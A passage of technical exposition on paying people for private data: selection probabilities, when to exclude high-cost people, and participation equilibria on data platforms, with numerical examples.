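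Suppose the budget is 1.5 per person. The square roots of 1, 16 and 16 average 3, so α is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The analyst buys with probability 1/2 from people with a cost of 1 and with probability 1/8 from the rest. The payment formula gives offers of 3.50 and 11 respectively. Average spending is (1.75 + 1.375 + 1.375)/3 = 1.5, which equals the budget. The worst-case variance is 5/n, compared with 6.33/n if everyone had the same probability.

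Using the average, 16, for both costs instead of 19 and 13 doesn't change the analyst's total spending, because the two costs have the same chance of being selected.

### Several averages and regression

Chen and colleagues show that the same menu remains optimal when the analyst estimates several averages from the same people, such as the shares who smoke and who have diabetes, and wants to minimise the sum of the variances. They also extend the result to linear regression, which estimates how a sensitive outcome, such as the severity of an illness, depends on public features such as age. They assume that cost is unrelated to the features but may be linked to the residual, the part of the outcome that the features don't explain. Suppose residuals lie between −1 and 2 and average zero. In the worst case for large samples, the most expensive third of agents, whose data has the largest weights,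 have a residual of 2 and the others have −1. To minimise variance alone, the analyst would double the selection probability where that third begins, because data with larger residuals is worth sampling more often. No truthful mechanism allows the probability to rise with cost, so the best rule gives the same probability to all agents in a middle range around that point and follows the inverse square root on either side, capped at 1.

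### How much the rule gains

While nobody's selection probability exceeds 1/2, the inverse-square-root rule lowers the average of 1/A, compared with equal probabilities, by the fraction

1 − (average of √v)²/(average of v)

The same fraction measures how much money the analyst can save without losing accuracy. Ziani notes in the thesis *Data* (2019) that minimising the variance for a given budget and minimising the budget for a given variance lead to the same trade-off. In the running example, the analyst could match the variance of 3/n that equal probabilities give by spending 0.489 per person instead of 0.5, a saving of 2.2%.

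The gain is this small because √v runs only from 1 to 1.73. If costs were spread evenly from 0 upwards, the saving with a small budget would be about a ninth. The saving is much larger when a small group has far higher costs than everyone else. If nine people in ten have a cost of 1, the saving with a small budget is 24% when the tenth person's cost is 2, 53% when it is 5 and 74% when it is 20.

These savings are large because raising the selection probability of a small, expensive group forces the analyst to pay more to the large, lower-cost group. When the higher cost is 20, its virtual cost is 20 + 19 × 9 = 191. With a budget of 1 per person, the best menu offers a choice between a 44% chance of selling for 2.37 and a 3.2% chance of selling for 20. The worst-case variance is 4.2/n, compared with 19/n if the analyst offers everyone a 5% chance of selling for 20.

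Even under the best menu, the expensive tenth of agents accounts for three fifths of the average of 1/A, and each data point bought from them has a weight of about 32. They receive only 6% of the money, but without them the analyst could pay everyone else 1 instead of 2.37.

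## When should the most expensive people be left out?

Suppose the analyst in the last example leaves out the tenth of the population with a cost of 20 by offering everyone a price of 1. The other nine tenths all sell, so the analyst pays an average of 0.9 per person in the population. No answer now has a weight above 1, whereas each answer from the expensive tenth had a weight of about 32 under the best unbiased menu.

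Leaving out the most expensive tenth can bias the estimate, because the analyst still divides by the whole population and so counts each missing person as a no. The estimate is right on average if none of them would answer yes, and too low by 0.1 if all of them would. The analyst has none of their answers and therefore knows only that the bias can't exceed the share left out.

Write u for that share. The expected squared error is then at most

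(1/n) × (average of 1/A over those kept) + u²

The average still covers the whole population, with the people left out counted as 0. The variance part is the bound that Roth and Schoenebeck minimised.

In the example, keeping everyone gives a bound of 5.21/n, and leaving out the most expensive tenth gives 0.9/n + 0.01. With 100 people, the bounds are 0.052 and 0.019, so the analyst does much better without the expensive tenth. With 1,000 people, they are 0.0052 and 0.0109, so the analyst does better to keep everyone. The two bounds are equal at about 430 people.

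### A mechanism that can ignore people

Chen and Zheng let the analyst choose whom to leave out, with the aim of making a confidence interval as short as possible. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true average with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their mechanism adds a rule U to the menu, where U(c) is the probability that the analyst ignores someone who states a cost of c:

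1. The agent states a cost c.
2. The analyst ignores the agent with probability U(c).
3. Otherwise, the analyst buys the data with probability A(c) and pays P(c).
4. The analyst computes the inverse-probability estimate, in which anyone ignored counts as 0.
5. The analyst reports an interval that runs from the estimate minus a margin to the estimate plus the margin plus the share ignored.

The margin is α × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted answers, including the zeros, and α depends on the confidence level. Ignoring people can only make the estimate too low, so the analyst adds the share ignored only to the top of the interval. For example, if the estimate is 0.42, the margin is 0.06 and the analyst ignored 10% of people, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.58.

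An agent with cost c now sells with probability (1 − U(c)) × A(c). This product replaces A(c) in the payment formula, and the mechanism is truthful as long as the product never rises with cost.

The expected length of the interval in the worst case is approximately

β × √(average of 1/A over those kept) + u, where β = 2α/√n

Chen and Zheng found this hard to minimise in general, so they minimise the sum of the squares of its two parts instead:

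β² × (average of 1/A over those kept) + u²

### One cut-off in virtual cost

Chen and Zheng prove that the best solution to the squared problem has a single cut-off H, where the analyst ignores everyone whose virtual cost is above H and keeps everyone below it. Among those kept, the selection probability follows the inverse-square-root rule, capped at 1, with the constant reset to use up the whole budget. If several people are exactly at H, the analyst may ignore each of them with the same probability. Where virtual cost does not rise steadily, H applies to the averaged virtual costs described earlier.

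The analyst ignores the most expensive people first because this lowers the variance. Suppose a cheap agent's answer would have a weight of 2 and an expensive agent's a weight of 4. The analyst moves a little of the probability of being ignored from the cheap agent to the expensive one, and adjusts A so that each still sells as often as before. Payments don't change, and neither does the bound on the bias, which depends only on how many people the analyst ignores. The expensive agent's part of the variance shrinks twice as fast as the cheap agent's part grows.

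The remaining problem is to find H. Suppose the analyst ignores one more person, the most expensive of those still in. This removes that person's 1/A from the sum. It also frees money to buy more often from everyone else, which lowers the sum by the same amount again. The variance part therefore falls by 2β²/(n × A), where A is the selection probability of the person removed. Meanwhile, u² rises by about 2u/n. The two changes balance when

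u = β²/A(last person kept)

As the analyst ignores more people, the last person kept becomes cheaper and has a higher A, so each further removal saves less and adds more bias. The total therefore has only one low point, which the analyst can find by binary search. At each step, the analyst tries the cut-off halfway down the remaining list of costs, compares the saving with the added bias, and discards the half that cannot contain the best cut-off. This takes about 10 steps for 1,000 people and 20 for a million.

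### What the factor of 2 allows

Chen and Zheng describe the result as a 2-approximation of the shortest interval. For any two positive numbers a and b, (a + b)² is between a² + b² and twice that. The squared length is therefore at most twice the minimum, so the interval is at most about 41% longer than the shortest possible.

A gap like this can arise even in simple cases. In the running example, costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the budget is 0.5 per person. With 1,000 people and α = 1.96, the usual figure for 95% confidence, minimising the sum of squares means leaving out 6.7% of people, and the interval has a length of about 0.292. Keeping everyone gives a length of 0.245.

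Nobody's selection probability reaches 1 here, so the analyst can minimise the interval's length directly. Under the inverse-square-root rule, the square root of the average of 1/A equals the average of √v over the people kept, divided by √B̄. Leaving out a small share of people with virtual cost v shortens the interval by β√v/√B̄ times that share and lengthens it by the share itself. The interval gets shorter overall only if v is above B̄/β², which is 32.5 in this example. The highest virtual cost is 3, so the analyst should keep everyone.

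For the population in which a tenth of people have a cost of 20, the same formula gives a limit of 65, and those people have a virtual cost of 191. Leaving them out shortens the interval from 0.283 to 0.218. Chen and Zheng use a larger α, at least 2.96 for 95% confidence, because their inequality does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. A larger α lowers the limit on v, which makes leaving people out more attractive.

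### The best cut-off in the running example

An analyst who cares about squared error loses nothing from the approximation, because the error bound at the start of this section is already a sum of squares and matches the squared problem with β = 1/√n. Chen and Zheng write that β = 1 gives the mean squared error, but this doesn't fit their formula. With β = 1, the analyst in the running example would leave out 63% of people at any population size, which amounts to again offering the single price of 1.37.

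Suppose the analyst keeps people with costs up to t, so that u = 2 − t. The average of √v over those kept, counting everyone else as 0, is

K = ((2t − 1)^(3/2) − 1)/3

and the error bound is 2K²/n + (2 − t)².

With n = 100, the bound is lowest at t = 1.955, which leaves out about 4.5% of people. The bound is then 0.0369 (0.0349 from variance and 0.0020 from bias), compared with 0.0391 when the analyst keeps everyone. The menu barely changes. Its highest price falls from 2 to 1.955, and the chance of selection rises from 21% to 22% for the most expensive people kept and from 36% to 38% for the cheapest. The analyst doesn't have to turn anyone away, because people with costs above 1.955 have no reason to accept any offer on the menu.

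| People in the population | Best share to leave out | Number of people left out | Bound if everyone is kept | Bound with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 0.0391 | 0.0369 |
| 1,000 | 0.48% | 4.8 | 0.003913 | 0.003890 |
| 10,000 | 0.048% | 4.8 | 0.0003913 | 0.0003910 |

The number of people to leave out (third column) hardly changes with the population size n. With β² = 1/n, the balance condition becomes u × n = 1/A, so this number equals the weight of the last person kept, which is slightly below 5 in this example whatever the population size. The share left out shrinks as n grows because the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, while the bias from leaving out a given share stays the same. The gain from the cut-off also shrinks, from 5.6% of the bound with 100 people to 0.6% with 1,000.

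The gain from leaving people out lasts longer when a few people cost far more than the rest. In the population where a tenth have a cost of 20, the best policy for 1,000 people is to leave out a random 26 of that tenth, about a quarter, which lowers the bound from 0.0052 to 0.0044.

### A fixed rule for dropping people

Researchers who estimate the effect of a treatment from observational data face a similar choice. They weight people by the inverse of their chance of having received the treatment, so a few people with very small chances can dominate the result. According to *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025), the standard response is to drop these people, usually by a rule of thumb that excludes anyone whose chance is below 10%. The estimate then describes only the people who remain.

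A fixed limit of this kind ignores the number of people, n. The most expensive tenth have a 3.2% chance of selection under the best unbiased menu, so the rule would always drop them. This is sensible with 100 people, but with 10,000 it would raise the error bound from 0.0005 to 0.0101. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) proposes reporting worst-case bounds on the bias from dropping people, much as Chen and Zheng do. Its bounds rest on explicit assumptions about how far the results for the people who remain apply to those dropped.

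### More responses or more complete responses

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, study the same trade-off in election polls, where people who refuse to answer are the ones missing. If a share P of the population would respond and the pollster has N responses, they recommend counting every missing person as half a yes. The largest expected squared error is then

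¼ × (P²/N + (1 − P)²)

The 1 − P in this formula is the share left out. An analyst buying data can get the same factor of ¼ by centring the answers on 1/2, as in the previous section. This cuts both parts of the error bound to a quarter, so the best cut-off does not change. With 100 people in the running example, the bound drops from 0.0369 to 0.0092.

Dominitz and Manski examine a poll of 1,532 American voters from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 people, about 1.4% of whom responded, and reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. The square root of the formula above gives 49 points, nearly all of it from the people who didn't respond. This is the worst case, in which all of them prefer the same candidate, but the responses alone can't rule it out.

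In *More Data or Better Data?* (2017), Dominitz and Manski compare a cheap survey that some people refuse with a more expensive one that everyone answers. If the cheap survey costs c₁ per response and the complete one c₂, the complete one has the smaller worst-case error once the total budget exceeds

(c₂ − P² × c₁)/(1 − P)²

In the running example, 95% of people accept a price of 1.95 and everyone accepts 2. By the formula, paying 2 is better once the total budget exceeds 96, which buys 49 responses at 1.95 or 48 at 2. Compared with the single price of 1.37, which only 37% accept, paying 2 is better once the budget reaches 4.5, enough for two complete responses at 2.

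The argument for including expensive people has been traced to a 1954 review of Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour. In that review, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey judged that it was worth spending far more to interview someone who had refused than to interview someone new. A new respondent only reduces the variance, while a former refuser also reduces the possible bias.

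### When the analyst knows something about the people left out

All these bounds allow for any possible answers from the people left out. An analyst who knows more about those answers can leave out more people. Suppose medical records, for example, establish that at most half of those left out would answer yes. The bias is then at most u/2, and the bias part of the error bound falls to u²/4. With 100 people in the running example, the best share to leave out rises from 4.5% to 15%, and the bound falls to 0.0319. With 1,000 people, the best share rises from 0.5% to 1.9%.

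A stronger assumption can remove the bias altogether. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) considers an analyst who can collect data from several sources, such as clinics, each with a fixed and known cost per person. People belong to groups, and the analyst knows each group's share at every source and in the population of interest. The stronger assumption is that people in the same group have the same distribution of data wherever the analyst finds them.

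In one example, an analyst wants the average body-mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state. The analyst learns whether someone is active only after paying for the measurement, so the analyst can't choose people by group.

The analyst averages the data within each group and then combines the group averages using the state's shares, a method called post-stratification. Harding and colleagues measure a collection plan by its effective sample size, which is the number of measurements from a perfectly representative sample that would give the same precision:

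effective sample size = N/(sum of q²/p over all groups)

N is the number of people measured, q is a group's share of the population and p is its share of the people measured. The table applies this to three ways of spending $1,000.

| Plan | Urban measurements | Rural measurements | Active people | Inactive people | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 346 |
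| Rural clinic only | 0 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Best plan | 152 | 424 | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The analyst could leave out the expensive rural clinic without introducing bias, because the urban clinic has patients from both groups. But the variance would be about 50% higher than under the best plan, which gives the rural clinic $848 of the $1,000. If a group appeared only at an expensive source, the analyst would have to buy from that source to avoid bias.

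Harding and colleagues prove that choosing the plan with the largest effective sample size and then post-stratifying is minimax optimal, so no other plan and estimator have a smaller worst-case error, apart from terms that become negligible as the budget grows. The worst-case squared error is approximately the largest variance within any group divided by the effective sample size. An error of 1% in the group shares raises the worst-case error by at most about 6%. In simulations with up to 20 groups and 20 sources, their plan beat several simpler ones, including collecting equally from every source and matching the population's mix of groups as closely as possible.

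Their result doesn't carry over directly to an analyst who pays individuals. The clinics charge known prices, so nobody gains by overstating a cost and virtual costs play no part. Applied to individuals, the assumption about groups means that people with high costs have the same data on average as people with low costs in the same group. This rules out the problem that led Roth and Schoenebeck to weight by the chance of selection.

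Suppose inactive people have an average body-mass index of 31 both at the rural clinic and across the state, but 29 at the urban clinic. An analyst who used only the urban clinic would underestimate the state's average by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, however many people the clinic measured. Under the best plan, 30 of the 348 inactive people would come from the urban clinic, and this error would be about 0.13 points.

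Pollsters depend on the same assumption when they weight responses by age or education. Dominitz and Manski cite a 2018 review of polling research, which notes that this weighting corrects the bias only if respondents resemble nonrespondents within each category. They add that a task force of American pollsters questioned this assumption after the 2020 election.

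## Who joins when people are free to stay away?

So far, joining has had no effect on agents unless the analyst selected them, so they only had to consider whether the payment would make up for the privacy they would lose if selected. Joining can matter in itself when the analyst is an online platform. Someone who installs a fitness app gets to use it, but the company learns something about them from their account, even if it never asks for their weight. People who don't install the app can lose privacy too, because the company can guess things about them from what their friends and relatives reveal.

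Liao and colleagues add these gains and losses to the menu of payments and selection probabilities. They published a short version in 2021 and the journal version in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2024.

### Three possible outcomes

Each agent ends up in one of three positions:

- An agent who stays away loses g(c), the privacy that leaks through other people's data.
- An agent who joins but isn't selected gains a benefit w(θ) from using the platform and loses h(c) in privacy.
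- An agent who joins and is selected gains w(θ) and the payment P(c), and loses c.

The cost c is the whole loss from joining and selling, so it already includes h(c). Being selected therefore adds only c − h(c) to an agent's loss from joining. Liao and colleagues assume that g(c) is at most h(c), since joining reveals at least as much as staying away, and that h(c) = bc, where b is between 0 and 1. The benefit w(θ) may grow with the participation rate θ, because many services are more useful when more people use them. The losses g(c) and h(c) may also grow with θ, but for now we assume they depend only on c.

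An honest agent who joins expects to gain

A(c) × (P(c) − (1 − b)c) − bc + w(θ)

An agent who stays away gets −g(c). Joining is at least as good if

A(c) × (P(c) − (1 − b)c) + w(θ) ≥ h(c) − g(c)

The left side is the average profit from selling plus the benefit of the platform. The right side is the extra privacy that an agent loses by joining, whether or not the analyst selects them.

In the running example, costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Let h = 0.4c, g = 0.2c and w = 0.1. The analyst offers everyone who joins a 50% chance of selling for 1.60. An agent with a cost of 1 expects to gain 0.20 by joining and to lose 0.20 by staying away, so they join. An agent with a cost of 2 expects to lose 0.50 by joining and 0.40 by staying away, so they don't.

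### The agent who is indifferent

An agent between these two finds joining and staying away equally good, and that agent's cost is the participation threshold ĉ. Everyone with a lower cost joins. They expect at least as much profit from selling as the agent at the threshold, because they could always state ĉ and sell on the same terms at a smaller loss. Joining also adds less to their privacy loss, under Liao and colleagues' assumption that h(c) − g(c) rises with cost. Without that assumption, the people with the highest costs might be the keenest to join if staying away exposed them to far more leakage than it did everyone else.

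The threshold depends on the participation rate through w(θ), and the participation rate in turn depends on the threshold. Suppose everyone expects a share θ of the population to join. Each person works out whether joining is worthwhile at that rate, and some share of them decide to join. If that share is also θ, then θ is an equilibrium participation rate. Nobody who joined regrets it, and nobody who stayed away wishes they had joined. With F(c) again standing for the share of people with a cost of at most c, the condition is

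θ = F(ĉ), where ĉ is the threshold when people expect θ

The analyst can choose a target for θ, read the threshold off the distribution of costs and set the payments accordingly, but can't choose who joins. In the running example, a target of 0.8 gives a threshold of 1.8.

### The payment that holds the threshold

An agent bears the loss bc and receives the benefit w whatever cost they state. Their stated cost affects only the chance of selection and the payment, so the conditions for honesty are the same as before, with the extra loss from selling, (1 − b)c, in place of c. The average profit from selling, A(c) × (P(c) − (1 − b)c), must now fall at the rate (1 − b) × A(c) as cost rises.

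In the earlier formula, the most expensive agents in the population made no profit, which fixed everyone else's payment. Now the indifferent agent fixes the payments. At a cost of ĉ, the average profit from selling must be exactly h(ĉ) − g(ĉ) − w. Adding up the falls in profit between c and ĉ gives the payment for everyone who joins:

P(c) = (1 − b)c + (1/A(c)) × ((1 − b) × ∫ A(z) dz + h(ĉ) − g(ĉ) − w), with the integral running from c to ĉ

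Liao and colleagues write this in a slightly different form, closer to the earlier formula. Their integral runs from c to C, the highest cost in the population, and a constant τ corrects for the part above the threshold:

P(c) = c − h(c) + (1/A(c)) × ((1 − b) × ∫ A(z) dz + τ), with the integral running from c to C

τ = h(ĉ) − g(ĉ) − w − (1 − b) × ∫ A(z) dz, with the integral running from ĉ to C

The constant τ is the same for every agent, so it doesn't affect which offer an agent prefers. Raising τ by 0.05 raises everyone's expected payment by 0.05 and makes joining more attractive to all. The integral gives agents a reason to report honestly, while τ determines how many join. If joining brings no gains or losses of its own and the analyst wants everyone to join, b and τ are both zero and the formula is the same as before.

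For example, suppose the analyst wants a threshold of 1.8 and selects people with a probability of 0.5 if their cost is at most 1.4 and 0.25 if it is higher. By the formula, the payment is 1.48 for the offer with a 50% chance of selection and 2.12 for the offer with a 25% chance. An agent with a cost of 1.4 expects a profit of 0.32 from either offer. An agent with a cost of 1.8 expects a profit of 0.26 from the 25% offer, which together with the benefit of 0.1 just covers the extra privacy loss of 0.36. An agent with a cost of 1.9 stays away, because joining would bring 0.345 in profit and benefit but a privacy loss of 0.38.

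### What a flat menu has to pay

A flat menu offers everyone the same payment and the same chance of selection. For a threshold of 1.8, the formula reduces to

P = 1.08 + 0.26/A

For an agent with a cost of 1.8, 1.08 is the extra loss from selling, and 0.26 is the extra privacy loss from joining, 0.36, minus the benefit of 0.1. The agent bears the 0.26 whether or not the analyst selects them but is paid only if selected, so the payment has to be larger when selection is less likely. The table shows the results for this agent under three menus that each bring in 80% of the population.

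| Chance of selection | Payment | Average payment per person who joins | Result if selected | Result if not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.53 | +0.42 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −0.36 | does not arise |

The average result is −0.36 in every row, which is also what this agent loses by staying away.

If an analyst cut the chance of selection from 0.5 to 0.25 but kept the payment at 1.60, the threshold would fall from 1.8 to 1.43 and the participation rate from 80% to 43%.

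Agents may also join for a payment below their cost. With a 50% chance of selection, the payment is 1.60, yet agents with costs between 1.6 and 1.8 join. When selection is certain, the payment of 1.34 is 0.46 below the threshold agent's cost of 1.8. Of this gap, 0.36 is privacy the agent would have lost anyway and 0.10 is the benefit of the platform. Liao and colleagues describe this as underpaying people for their data and connect it to the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. Agents with a cost of 1.8 are worse off than if the platform didn't exist, but they join because staying away would leave them no better off.

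The payment has to rise as selection becomes less likely only if the extra privacy loss from joining is larger than the benefit. If w were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the formula would be P = 1.08 − 0.14/A, and the analyst would pay 0.80 for a 50% chance of selection but 0.52 for a 25% chance. People would join for the platform and accept the risk of selection, since an agent with a cost of 1.8 would lose 1.08 by selling and receive 0.80. A menu like this works only if people who join can't refuse to sell. If they could refuse, everyone would join at a payment of 0.80, but the two thirds with costs above 1.33 would keep their data.

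### One menu, three participation rates

Liao and colleagues prove that a menu is truthful and induces the target rate at equilibrium if and only if the selection probability never rises with cost and the payments follow their formula. Under such a menu, if people expect the target rate, exactly that share of them will want to join. The result doesn't rule out other rates with this property.

Suppose the benefit grows with the number of users, so that w = 0.6θ, and the losses are 0.4c and 0.2c as before. The analyst wants half the population to join, which means a threshold of 1.5, and plans to buy data from half of those who join. At the target rate the benefit is 0.3, the same as the threshold agent's extra privacy loss, so the formula gives a payment of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90.

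With this menu, an agent joins if 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6c) + 0.6θ is at least 0.2c, that is, if

c ≤ 0.9 + 1.2θ

| Rate people expect | Highest cost at which joining pays | Share who want to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.8 | 80% |
| 100% | 2.1 | 100% |

Participation rates of 0%, 50% and 100% are all equilibria. If agents expect nobody else to join, the platform is useless, and a 50% chance of receiving 0.90 isn't enough to attract even those who would join for the least money. If they expect everyone else to join, the platform is useful enough to attract them all.

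Of the three equilibria, only the analyst's target of 50% is unstable. Suppose people can see how many have joined and keep revising their decisions. Any gap between the actual rate and 50% then grows by a fifth in each round. A rate of 55% rises to 56%, then 57.2%, and reaches 100% after 13 rounds, while a rate of 45% falls to 44% and reaches 0% in the same number of rounds. The equilibria at 0% and 100% are stable because people return to them after a small disturbance.

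The analyst expected to spend 0.225 per person in the population. If everyone joins, spending is 0.45 per person, twice the expected amount, and if nobody joins, the analyst spends nothing and has no data.

There is only one equilibrium if the gains and losses from joining don't depend on how many others join. In the example with w = 0.1, an agent's decision is the same whatever rate they expect, so 80% is the only equilibrium. When the benefit grows with θ, there may be more than one, depending on how strongly people's decisions respond to θ. If the analyst in the last example bought from everyone who joined, instead of half, the formula would still give a payment of 0.90, but an agent would join if c ≤ 1.125 + 0.75θ. Even if nobody expected others to join, the 12.5% with the lowest c would join for the payment. The platform would then be useful enough to attract 21.9%, and the rate would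 continue to rise towards 50%. Starting from 100%, it would fall towards 50%, so 50% is the only equilibrium.

A higher chance of selection has this effect because it makes the gain from joining fall faster as a person's cost rises, so an increase in the benefit attracts fewer additional people. In this example, 50% participation is the only equilibrium if the chance of selection is above two thirds. This stability is more expensive for the analyst, since buying from everyone who joins costs 0.45 per person instead of 0.225.

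### A platform that resells data

The same problem appears in a model where the platform pays its users nothing. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (Sen, Wang and Ziani, 2024) studies a platform that sells its users' data to outside buyers. Each buyer has a fixed budget and buys from randomly chosen users until the money or the data runs out. A user with privacy valuation v loses v for every buyer who obtains their data. A higher resale price protects users, because the buyers can afford less data.

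Sen and colleagues find that if the benefit of using the platform is constant and valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is only one positive participation rate at each resale price, except possibly at one price. If the benefit is proportional to the number of users, the same price can have several possible rates.

For example, suppose a single buyer can afford data from a quarter of the population, and the benefit to each user is half the participation rate. If half the population joins, the buyer obtains data from half of the participants. A user with valuation v then expects to lose 0.5v and gains 0.25, so people with valuations up to 0.5 join, which is half the population. If everyone joins, the buyer obtains data from a quarter of the participants. Each user then expects to lose at most 0.25 and gains 0.5, so everyone wants to join.

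When the resale price rises by a quarter, the partial rate falls from 50% to 40%, although users now have more privacy. Sen and colleagues explain this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which falling participation makes the platform less useful and drives more people away. But the partial rate is also a tipping point. At the higher price, if 45% have joined, about 51% want to. Fewer people therefore have to join before the rest want to follow, which is better for the platform than a fall in participation.

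A constant benefit doesn't always rule out multiple equilibria either. When Sen and colleagues replaced the evenly spread valuations with a distribution based on a survey of privacy attitudes, some of their simulations with a low, constant benefit had several equilibrium participation rates at the same price. The buyers' budgets are fixed, so each user who joins makes the buyers less likely to pick any given other user, and this alone can make joining more attractive as more people join.

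### Making the target the only outcome

*Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) addresses the same difficulty for competing firms that can pool their demand forecasts through a platform. It requires that joining be profitable for a firm that hasn't joined, however many others have, even if none have. No partial participation rate can then be an equilibrium, because any firm still outside would want to join.

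The same test applies to the example with w = 0.6θ and a 50% chance of selection. When a share θ of the population has joined, the next person to join has a cost of 1 + θ and gains by joining if the payment is above 1 − 0.2θ. This threshold is highest when nobody has joined, so any payment above 1 makes full participation the only equilibrium. Once everyone has joined, a payment of 0.80 is enough to keep them on the platform, so the analyst pays about 25% more to rule out the other outcomes.

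Economists call this designing for the worst equilibrium. *Contracting for Coordination* discusses contracts for a principal (the person making the offers) who wants the best guaranteed payoff across all the equilibria that the offers allow. Such a principal may treat similar people unequally. In the example, the analyst could offer slightly more than 1 to a randomly chosen five sixths of the population and 0.80 to the rest. People in the larger group would join for the money, which would make the platform useful enough to attract the others. Full participation would again be the only equilibrium, at an average payment of about 0.97. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* studies a more elaborate version, in which the principal ranks the agents and makes offers that lead them to accept one after another.

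These methods aim for full participation, but an analyst may want only half the population to join. A payment that changes with the number of people who join can achieve this. Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, calls such prices insulating tariffs and shows that a platform can use them to reach any level of participation. In the example, the analyst would announce a payment of 1.5 − 1.2θ, where θ is the share that joins. If 50% join, the payment is 0.90, as before. If only 30% join, it rises to 1.14, which makes up for the platform being less useful. Whatever the others do, an agent with a cost below 1.5 gains by joining and an agent with a cost above 1.5 loses, so 50% is the only equilibrium. The analyst can do this because they know how many people have joined before any payments are due.

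The analyst has to adjust the payment for the change in the benefit but keep the target threshold at 1.5. If the analyst also recalculated the threshold from the actual rate, the payment would be 1 − 0.2θ, and every rate from 0% to 100% would be an equilibrium.

### When one person's decision counts

Liao and colleagues assume that the population is so large that no single agent's decision changes the participation rate. An agent can then treat θ as given when deciding whether to join and what cost to state. Agents don't have to guess what each of the others will do, but they still need to form an expectation of the overall rate.

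For a large platform, the assumption is nearly true. With 1,000 people and w = 0.6θ, one person who joins raises the benefit by 0.0006, which hardly affects anyone's decision. With ten people, one person raises it by 0.06. An agent with a cost below 1.02 would then join even if nobody else did, and there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten has such a cost. With 12 or more people, nobody would join alone, so a rate of zero is an equilibrium again.

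The actual rate tends to be closer to the target in a larger population. The formula uses the distribution of costs, but in a population of 1,000 drawn from that distribution, the share of people with costs below 1.5 typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. With 100 people, the typical difference is 5 points. At an unstable equilibrium, a difference of this size is enough to start the rate moving towards 0% or 100% if people can see how many have joined and change their minds.

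People who decide together can change the outcome even in a large population. If half the population had joined the platform and a trade union persuaded 10% of the population to leave, participation would fall to 40%, which is below the tipping point. Under the fixed payment of 0.90, the remaining participants would then leave too.

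## How do the joining threshold and the selection probabilities compete for one budget?

An analyst who has already persuaded 80% of the population to join must divide any extra money between two uses. Higher payments would persuade people with higher costs to join, which reduces the bias from missing people. Raising the selection probability of those who have already joined reduces the variance.

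### Why weighting cannot replace the people who stay away

The inverse-probability estimator is unbiased for joiners because the analyst knows each joiner's chance of selling. People whose costs are above the participation threshold ĉ do not join, so they cannot be selected. The menu may list a selection probability for a cost of 1.9, but if nobody with that cost joins, their actual chance of selling is zero and the analyst has no answers from them to weight.

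Survey offices weight responses to correct for nonresponse, but this works only if some people of every kind respond. In the model of Liao and colleagues, people join if and only if their cost is below the threshold, so no joiner can represent the people with a cost of 1.9. Dominitz and Manski also cite a 1998 analysis by Horowitz and Manski, in which conventional weighting could make the bias worse when the analyst knew nothing about why people had not responded.

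Liao and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the number of people who joined, not by the whole population. The estimate is then right on average for the joiners, and it falls short of the population average by

(1 − θ) × (average among non-joiners − average among joiners)

In the running example, suppose again that x is 1 exactly when cost is above 1.5, and that the threshold is 1.8. Then 37.5% of the joiners would answer yes, as would all the non-joiners. The estimate averages 0.375 and the truth is 0.5. The gap of 0.125 is the share of non-joiners, 0.2, times the difference between the two groups' yes rates, 0.625. Dividing by the whole population would count every non-joiner as a no and give 0.3. Dividing by the joiners assumes that non-joiners resemble the average joiner, which is also a guess.

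### The weighted sum of bias and variance

Liao and colleagues let the analyst choose a weight γ between 0 and 1 and minimise the worst case of

γ × variance + (1 − γ) × |bias|

The worst-case analysis assumes that people with higher costs are at least as likely to answer yes. Income and body-mass index are possible examples, since people with high values may be more reluctant to reveal them. An analyst who expects the opposite can swap the coding of yes and no. The assumption fails when the analyst doesn't know the direction of the relationship.

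Let q(c) be the share of agents with cost c who would answer yes, and m the average of q among joiners. With n people in the population, the weighted sum is at most

γ × (1/(θn)) × (average of q/A among joiners − m²) + (1 − γ) × (1 − θ) × (1 − m)

The parts have these meanings:

- θn is the number of joiners. If the selection probabilities stay the same, more joiners mean a smaller variance.
- The average of q/A among joiners, minus m², is the variance of one joiner's weighted answer. It grows when the analyst rarely selects people who answer yes.
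- 1 − θ is the share of the population that stays away.
- 1 − m is the largest possible gap between non-joiners and joiners. Non-joiners have higher costs, so by assumption they answer yes at least as often as joiners, and in the worst case they all do.

When the data can take any value between 0 and 1, the same expression is an upper bound.

The assumption prevents the two errors from both being largest at once. If the analyst selects fewer than half of the joiners, the variance is largest when every joiner would answer yes, but then every non-joiner would also answer yes and there is no bias. The bias is largest when every joiner would answer no, and then all the data is zero, so the variance is zero.

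### What it costs to get people to join

In the payment formula for a platform, each joiner's average payment, A × P, has three parts: the extra loss from selling, the extra money that keeps the joiner honest, and a fixed amount that makes the agent at the threshold willing to join. Adding these up over all joiners gives

spending per person = (average of A(c) × v(c), counting non-joiners as 0) + J

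v(c) = (1 − b) × (c + F(c)/f(c))

J = θ × (h(ĉ) − g(ĉ) − w(θ))

Here v is the earlier virtual cost multiplied by 1 − b, because selling adds only (1 − b)c to a joiner's loss.

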